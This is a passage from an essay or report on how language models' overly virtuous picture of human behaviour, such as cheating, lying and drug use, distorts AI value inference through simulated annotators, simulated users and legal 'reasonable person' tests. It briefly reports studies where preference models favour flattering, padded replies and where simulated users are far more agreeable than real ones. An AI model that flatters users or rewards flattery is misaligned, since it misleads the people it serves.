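A language model might also get β wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* finds that models overestimate people's rationality, which amounts to setting β too high and makes inferred preferences too weak. If β is really 1 but the system assumes 2, the flattering 10% gives an advantage of 1.10, fairly close to the correct 0.85. The two errors partly cancel in this example, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

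### Choices that people never had

Some students are honest because a teacher is standing next to them. Suppose that only half of the students could have cheated, and that 30% of those did, so the overall rate is 15%. A system that assumes all the students could have cheated will infer that honesty has an advantage of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, when the correct value is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The inferred preference for honesty is about twice as strong as it should be, even though the count of cheats is accurate.

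The same 15% is compatible with very different values, depending on how many students had the opportunity.

| Students who could cheat | Cheating rate among them | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 75% | −1.10 |

In the last row, students with an opportunity prefer cheating. Neither a language model's estimate of how many people cheat nor an ordinary survey question about the past year shows which row applies. If the model also understates the overall rate, the errors add up. An estimate of 5%, with everyone treated as having had the choice, gives an advantage of 2.94, about three and a half times the true 0.85.

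Freedman and colleagues call this kind of mistake choice set misspecification. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging and paying more.

They tested several versions of the mistake in simple computer worlds. A simulated person demonstrated a path across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's preferences from it. They measured how much worse the robot then acted than it would have with the correct set of options. In the version closest to the exam, the robot assumes the person had options they didn't have.

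If the person would have made the same choice with the missing options available, the robot did no worse on average. If they would have preferred one of those options, the average loss was 0.23. Similarly, in the exam example, if the two halves of the class are alike, 70% of the students without an opportunity would have been honest anyway, so the system is right to count them as honest but wrong about the other 30%.

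The average loss was much larger, at 2.06, when the robot also overlooked options that the person did have and the best option was one the person lacked. The robot can then infer the opposite of the truth. For example, a student might have to either copy an essay or hand in nothing and lose her scholarship. She would gladly take an extension, but the teacher has refused one. A system that thinks she could have had the extension, and doesn't know that she could hand in nothing, will conclude that she likes copying.

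These averages come from only 24 cases for each type of mistake, and a few extreme cases account for much of the 2.06. The median loss was zero for every type, so most mistakes about the options didn't change what the robot did.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume people had too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst cases less likely. But this advice has a drawback for sensitive behavior. In the exam, assuming that everyone could have cheated doubles the apparent preference for honesty.

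### Different motives behind the same rate

A cheating rate of 30% could mean that 30% of students always cheat, or that every student cheats 30% of the time. In the first case, the average advantage of 0.85 doesn't fit any individual student, and a system that applied it to each of them would trust the cheaters too much and the others too little.

Repeated observations can show whether the same students always cheat or every student sometimes does. Suppose each student sits two exams, and 30% cheat on each. If the same students always cheat, 30% will cheat twice and 70% never. If every student independently has a 30% chance of cheating on each exam, 9% will cheat twice, 42% once and 49% never.

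*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to preferences rather than misconduct. The researchers asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and showed some of them the same pair again about four weeks later. People repeated their choice 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that people answered as if at random in about 30% of cases, so an average split of 71% to 29% in the observed choices corresponded to about 80% to 20% in people's actual preferences.

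Asking a language model twice can't replace observing people twice. In the study, GPT-5.4's repeated choices had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for people. The 0.83 reflects the model's own consistency, so it can't show whether a group of students contains a few habitual cheats or many occasional ones.

Students may also be honest only because they are afraid of getting caught. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 1 unit, and honesty's advantage of 0.85 is the value students place on honesty plus the expected punishment for cheating, minus that gain. The value of honesty and the expected punishment must then add up to 1.85. That total could come entirely from caring about honesty or entirely from fear of punishment.

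An experiment that removes the risk of detection, such as a private die roll, can separate these explanations. If fear was the only reason for honesty, the advantage drops to −1 and 73% of students cheat, whereas the rate stays at 30% if fear played no part. A language model that only reports how many students cheat in supervised exams doesn't provide this comparison.

### What behavior alone can't settle

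More experiments don't remove every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this behavior into a reward function and a planner, which is everything that leads from values to action, including biases and mistakes.

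Any reward function provably fits a person's behavior if the observer may freely choose the planner, the process that turns the reward function into actions. For example, three different accounts perfectly predict the actions of a student who never cheats. She might want exactly what she does at every moment, including her slips. She might want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time. Or she might want nothing and have a planner that produces honest behavior regardless.

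Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three odd accounts are among the simplest, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the account. Preferring simpler accounts, which is how people usually rule out contrived ones, therefore doesn't rule these out. A sensible account is probably longer because it has to specify which of the student's actions are mistakes, though the paper argues for this without proving it. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the student values honesty or hates it.

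An observer therefore needs assumptions about values or rationality that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The noisy-choice rule is one such assumption. It rules out the student who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it also treats every mistake as random, when many human mistakes are systematic. The result still leaves hope for value modeling, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

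A language model that has learned people's judgments might supply these assumptions, but the result would then depend on how it interprets motives as well as on its statistics. Suppose it correctly estimates that 30% of students cheat, but treats half of the cheating as slips under pressure that don't reflect what the students want. If a system ignores those cases, honesty's advantage rises from 0.85 to ln(70/15), or 1.54. The models in the whistleblower study interpreted motives more charitably than people did, so this tendency is possible, though nobody seems to have tested it. It could even be correct, if half of the cheats did act against their own values, but the cheating rate doesn't show whether they did.

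### Simulated preferences in training

A language model's picture of people probably affects value modeling mainly when developers use the model in place of the people whose preferences they want to learn. No published study seems to have traced an error about private conduct through to the inferred values, but researchers have measured parts of the process.

This happens in preference data, for example. The noisy-choice rule can turn annotators' choices between two replies into rewards, just as it does with honesty and cheating. If real annotators are evenly split but 70% of simulated ones prefer the politer reply, that reply gets an unwarranted reward advantage of 0.85.

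*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates individual annotators using examples of their own judgments. To test it, the researchers recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments about the helpfulness or harmlessness of chatbot conversations. Comparing these judgments with the simulated ones can show where a simulated annotator differs from the real person.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used a weaker check. A language model wrote preference statements for invented people, and these were then used to train an assistant. Human raters judged whether each preference was coherent, fitted the person and suited the activity. A preference can pass this check even if few real people share it. Suppose every invented student prefers a quiet evening to a party with drugs. Each statement is plausible, and a rater who sees them one at a time can't tell that the students who would prefer the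 party are missing.

Flaws in preference data can also grow during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how preference models, which learn to predict which reply people will prefer, respond to features such as length. On average, the trained models favored these features (correlation of 0.36), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12). The study examined features of replies rather than beliefs about conduct, so it shows only that such amplification can happen.

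### Simulated users

Developers also use language models to simulate an assistant's users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated users with real ones. First, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

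The simulation put the four models in the same order as people did, and its average scores correlated with theirs at 0.98. But it identified a given person's favorite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings agreed with their rankings about the favorite 69% of the time. A developer could therefore use the simulation to choose one model for everyone, but would learn little from it about what a particular person wants.

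The simulated users were also much more agreeable, averaging 3.41 on a 1-to-10 scale of excessive praise and agreement, compared with 1.18 for real users. They tended to discuss general policy topics such as remote work, while conversations about abortion, immigration in the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians came almost entirely from real people. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training. The study didn't measure honesty, but simulated users who avoid sensitive topics give an assistant few chances to learn what people want on those topics.

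The error has a practical consequence in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were polite, volunteered the relevant information and put up with the agents' mistakes.

An agent that learns from such customers could misjudge real people. If none of them makes a false refund claim, an agent that applies the noisy-choice rule will infer that customers find lying infinitely unattractive, and may approve almost any claim. This example is an extrapolation from the simulated customers' manners rather than a finding about fraud. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator changes the assistant trained with it, so evidence about these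 effects is still new.

### Asking a model what people value

A researcher can also ask a model to choose as a person would, instead of inferring values from behavior. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried this with encouraging results, giving GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories as their human participants before the human results were public. The model's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with a random participant's choices, compared with 0.22 between two participants, partly because the model's choices are less noisy. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the story that most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs, and in 92% when it reasoned first.

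The stories varied in income, length of life and other things, so the researchers could calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life. Their figures imply that GPT-5.4 valued longevity about 45% more than people did when it answered directly, and about 127% more when it reasoned first. Only the second difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The model did not consistently lean toward values that may sound admirable, such as putting life before money. When it answered directly, it gave hardship at work about 31% less weight than people did, but after reasoning it gave it about 75% more.

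People have little reason to hide that they want a long life or a pleasant job, so this success may not extend to preferences they are ashamed of. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that models might reproduce biases in human answers that only look like preferences.

Expressing values in money corrects for random answers. They weaken the apparent effects of income and longevity by the same proportion, so the weakening cancels out when the researcher divides one effect by the other. β cancels out in the same way, but a flattering picture of people would not. Suppose 30% of people cheat for $5 and 50% cheat for $10. Honesty is worth $10 to them, because at that amount they are equally likely to cheat or be honest. If a model predicts that 10% would cheat for $5 and 21% for $10, it is right about how much an extra dollar raises the log-odds of cheating, but its predictions imply that honesty is worth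 about $18. Researchers could check a real model for this error by offering people different amounts in a private die-roll game and comparing the cheating rate at each amount with the model's prediction.

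## Learning values from what people do or from what they approve of

If 30% of students cheat and a language model estimates 10%, the model is wrong about how common cheating is, but it is less clearly wrong about the students' values. Some students who cheat may be ashamed of it, and a system that inferred their values from the cheating would get those values wrong. A flattering picture of people could therefore be inaccurate about their conduct and still be a reasonable guide to what they care about.

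### Desires that people don't want

Economists call a preference "revealed" if an observer infers it from someone's choices, and "stated" if the person reports it when asked (*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, 2022). The two often differ. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 readers said interested them with the categories they clicked on. The category a reader clicked on most was among their stated interests 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% expected by chance, so the statements were informative. But on average, only 23% of the categories in either set were in both.

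Neither kind of preference shows whether people approve of what they want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this gap between wanting and approving in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People can have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that makes them act.

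Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wishes the second desire would win. When he takes the drug anyway, he may feel moved by "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage Pomona College quotes. A willing addict is content with the craving. A wanton addict has the same conflict as the unwilling one but doesn't care which desire wins. All three take the drug, so a system that sees only their conduct would infer the same values for each. The addicts are imaginary, though, and the example doesn't show how many real drug users resemble each of them.

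### Reasons to idealize

Someone who wants AI to serve people well might argue that the unwilling addict's real preference is to stop. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) applies a more general version of this argument to recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. It contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many users complain about online outrage but still engage with it, and a system that learned only from their clicks would treat outrage as something they like.

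What people do has no obvious moral authority either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions why revealed preferences should carry any weight in deciding what AI does, since they are at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy and can reflect entrenched discrimination. If landlords routinely turn away tenants of one race, a system that learned from their choices would learn to do the same, while a system that underestimated how often they did this might treat the tenants better.

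Socially desirable answers also carry information about norms. A student who falsely denies cheating presumably expects someone to disapprove of it. If thousands of students do the same, their answers are good evidence of a norm against cheating, even though they are poor evidence about cheating itself. Some of these students probably lie to protect their self-image, which suggests they accept the norm themselves.

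Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate. A good accountant, for example, doesn't decide how to behave by working out how much tax clients would like to evade. For an assistant like this, a mistake about how many people evade taxes would do less harm.

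These are good reasons to give weight to what people approve of, but they don't justify a false account of what people do. For example, a system has to know that the unwilling addict takes the drug in order to help him stop.

### What an idealized picture leaves out

What people say they approve of can reflect social pressure as well as conviction. A drug user who says drug use is wrong may believe it, or he may be worried about his job. Even his private wish to stop could come from pressure, if his family taught him to despise addicts. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, notes that a desire might count as truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, whether or not we freely adopted it. By that standard, if drugs are central to the man's friendships, his desire to use them might be more his own than his wish to quit.

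People also hide conduct they fully endorse. A gay man in a country where homosexuality is illegal has good reason to deny his relationship in a survey. A system that took the denial as his considered preference would infer the opposite of what he values. Similarly, a woman might tell a nervous friend that his terrible wedding speech went well. She may agree that lying is wrong in general and still think she did the right thing. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the ideal number of lies in a week. It answered zero, which would exclude even a lie like hers.

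The people with the strongest reasons to hide something are the most likely to be missing from the record, along with their interests. If most drug users deny using drugs, a city that plans its health services from their answers will provide too little for them. Simulated people can make this worse, since GPT-4o's simulated users rarely raised the divisive topics that real users discussed.

A system that overestimates people's virtue also gives poor advice. If a chatbot's answers presume that its user doesn't take drugs, it may not warn her that cocaine is more dangerous with alcohol. Rules can fail for the same reason. Suppose an employer with 400 workers plans to dismiss anyone who fails a drug test, because a model estimates that 5% will fail. The employer expects to lose 20 people. If 25% fail, it must dismiss 100 or stop enforcing the rule.

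### Drug use in an invented city

Suppose 300 of a city's 1,000 adults used an illegal drug last year. Suppose also that researchers could find out which adults endorse drug use, meaning that on reflection they would choose to use drugs at least occasionally.

| | Endorse it | Don't endorse it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used drugs | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Didn't use drugs | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

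The 100 people who endorse drug use but abstain may face drug tests at work or lack the money.

A system that learned only from conduct would conclude that 300 people want drugs and 700 don't. It might recommend parties with drugs to all 300, including the 120 who would rather stop. A system that learned only from approval would conclude that 280 people want drugs. It would offer nobody help with stopping, because its data wouldn't show that 120 of the other 720 are users. If people had to state their approval in public, perhaps only 50 would admit to endorsing drug use, and the system would then underestimate the need for safety advice among the 180 willing users.

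A system with both facts about each person could offer safety advice to the 180 and help with stopping to the 120. It could also avoid assuming that the 100 reluctant abstainers value sobriety.

Of the 1,000 people, 220 do the opposite of what they approve of. Someone who compared only the totals for conduct and endorsement might miss this and conclude that people generally do what they approve of, because the totals are almost equal, at 300 and 280. With the same totals, the number of users who want to stop could be as low as 20, if all 280 people who endorse drug use were users, or as high as 300, if none of them were.

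Two accurate surveys of different people therefore can't show how many users want help, so researchers have to ask the same people both questions. A language model could likewise state both totals correctly and be badly wrong about the overlap. Asking the model what share of people would give each of the four combinations of answers is probably better than having it simulate residents and counting their answers, since *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a failure of such sampling to post-training.

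### Measuring conduct and endorsement separately

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems* argues that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. In the invented city, this means measuring what people approve of as well as what they do. The best data on what people do are tests or records, together with information about who had the opportunity to do it. To learn what people approve of, researchers need private answers about each person's own life, because "Is drug use wrong?" is a different question from "Would you like to be someone who never uses drugs?"

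Asking each person once may not be enough to learn their values. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as a single quantity that reflects someone's true preference, since it can vary with the question, the person's mood and the time since the experience. For example, someone may regret on Sunday morning a choice she would have defended on Friday night. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that cognitive biases typically prevent people from stating their preferences accurately, even in simple settings.

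Language models can give separate answers about what is common and what is ideal. When Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 what percentage of students cheat on an exam, it answered 67.3% on average, and it gave zero as the ideal. When they asked for the first number that came to mind, the average answer was 3.35. On 24 of 36 topics, the first number differed from GPT-4's own average in the direction of its ideal, which the researchers interpret as a drift from what is likely toward what is ideal.

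If they are right, a vague question about behavior would get a blend of the two. But 32 of the 36 first numbers were between 2 and 6 regardless of topic, including an answer of 3.7 calories a day, so GPT-4 may have just been naming small numbers. The study also compared GPT-4's answers only with each other, not with human conduct, so it doesn't show whether the 67.3% is right.

People's answers about what they endorse have a similar problem, because researchers can't check them against a record. A blood test can detect drug use that someone denies, but researchers have no test for whether a user really wants to stop. If 45 of the 180 willing users falsely said they wanted to stop because it sounded better, the apparent number of unwilling users would rise from 120 to 165, more than half of all users.

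False denials of drug use can also make the result too low or too high, depending on who lies. Suppose 40% of the 300 users want to stop, but 60 of the 300 deny using drugs. If all 60 want to stop, the survey will find that 25% of the remaining 240 users do. If none of the 60 want to stop, it will find 50%.

Developers may also wrongly judge endorsement data by how well it predicts behavior. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has widely abandoned recommender systems that use people's ratings because they predict behavior less well. Predictive accuracy doesn't measure whether a system helps people act as they would like to. An unwilling addict's wish to stop, for example, would count only as a bad prediction of what they will do.

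What people do and what they approve of also influence each other. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) cites evidence that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. A model that overstated how honest people are could therefore make its readers less tolerant of lying, and one that understated it could make them more tolerant. The first effect is perhaps the best practical argument for a flattering picture of human behavior, but that picture would mislead people about each other.

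Even accurate data on what people do and what they approve of wouldn't show which to follow when the two conflict. For example, a cocaine user who wishes he didn't want the drug may still ask where to buy some tonight. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) observes that little is known about how users weigh their values against each other, even for news feeds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would settle such cases by asking what a good assistant should do, which requires a judgment that neither kind of data provides.

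### Average people and reasonable people

Courts face a similar choice when they ask what a reasonable person would do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) traces the idea to an English case of 1837 and describes a long dispute over whether the reasonable person does what most people do or what people ought to do. In 1932, the American judge Learned Hand took the second view, writing that courts can require some precautions even if everyone neglects them.

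Ordinary people seem to combine what is common with what is ideal when they judge what is reasonable. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked participants for average, ideal and reasonable figures on a range of legal questions. They put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the reasonable delay at 10. For the time in which a customer can return a product, they gave an average of 4 weeks, an ideal of 6 and a reasonable period of 5. The reasonable delay is 30% of the way from the ideal to the average and the reasonable return period is halfway, so no single weighting fits both. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, also concludes from recent studies that people use an intermediate standard.

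A model's mistake about what is common could therefore change what people consider reasonable. If a model's output led jurors to believe that the average delay was 12 weeks instead of 17, and they weighed the average and the ideal as before, they would call 8.5 weeks reasonable. The jurors would then hold prosecutors to a stricter standard even though their ideals had not changed.

Arbel wants courts to use models as a check on judges' intuitions, and sorts legal standards into three kinds. Some are descriptive, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and here a model should match people as closely as possible. Others are normative, such as whether a precaution is worth its cost. A model shouldn't decide these, but it can show when a court is departing from public opinion. Negligence is a hybrid of the two, so a model can supply evidence about ordinary judgments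 while the court decides what people should do.

To see whether models could do this, Arbel repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with eight models. The experiments measured people's judgments, not their conduct. In the negligence experiment, human participants judged someone who skipped a precaution far more harshly when told that 90% of people take it than when told that 10% do. The models' judgments shifted in the same direction, but by more. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters.

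Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, also argue that courts can use models as evidence of common practice. The case is strongest in trademark law, where a brand name can lose protection if most people use it as an ordinary word. In contract law, some scholars object that filling gaps with the terms most parties would choose can entrench existing disadvantages. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren warn that using a system trained on past decisions can conflate what is with what ought to be. For sensitive behavior, a court might not even get an accurate picture of what people do, because a model's output may reflect what they admit or write about.

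Current models can also fail at the descriptive task. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) had hundreds of people rate how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were, from 0 to 10, and gave three models those people's demographic profiles. The human ratings differed from the group average by 2.03 points on average, while the models' average errors were 2.52 for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.

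The models also erred in different directions. Claude's ratings averaged 2.34 points too low and Gemini's 0.81 too high, so a court's impression of jurors' views would depend on which model it consulted. Some models did worse at simulating jurors who were poor, less educated or from marginalized ethnic groups, whose views a judge may be least able to guess.
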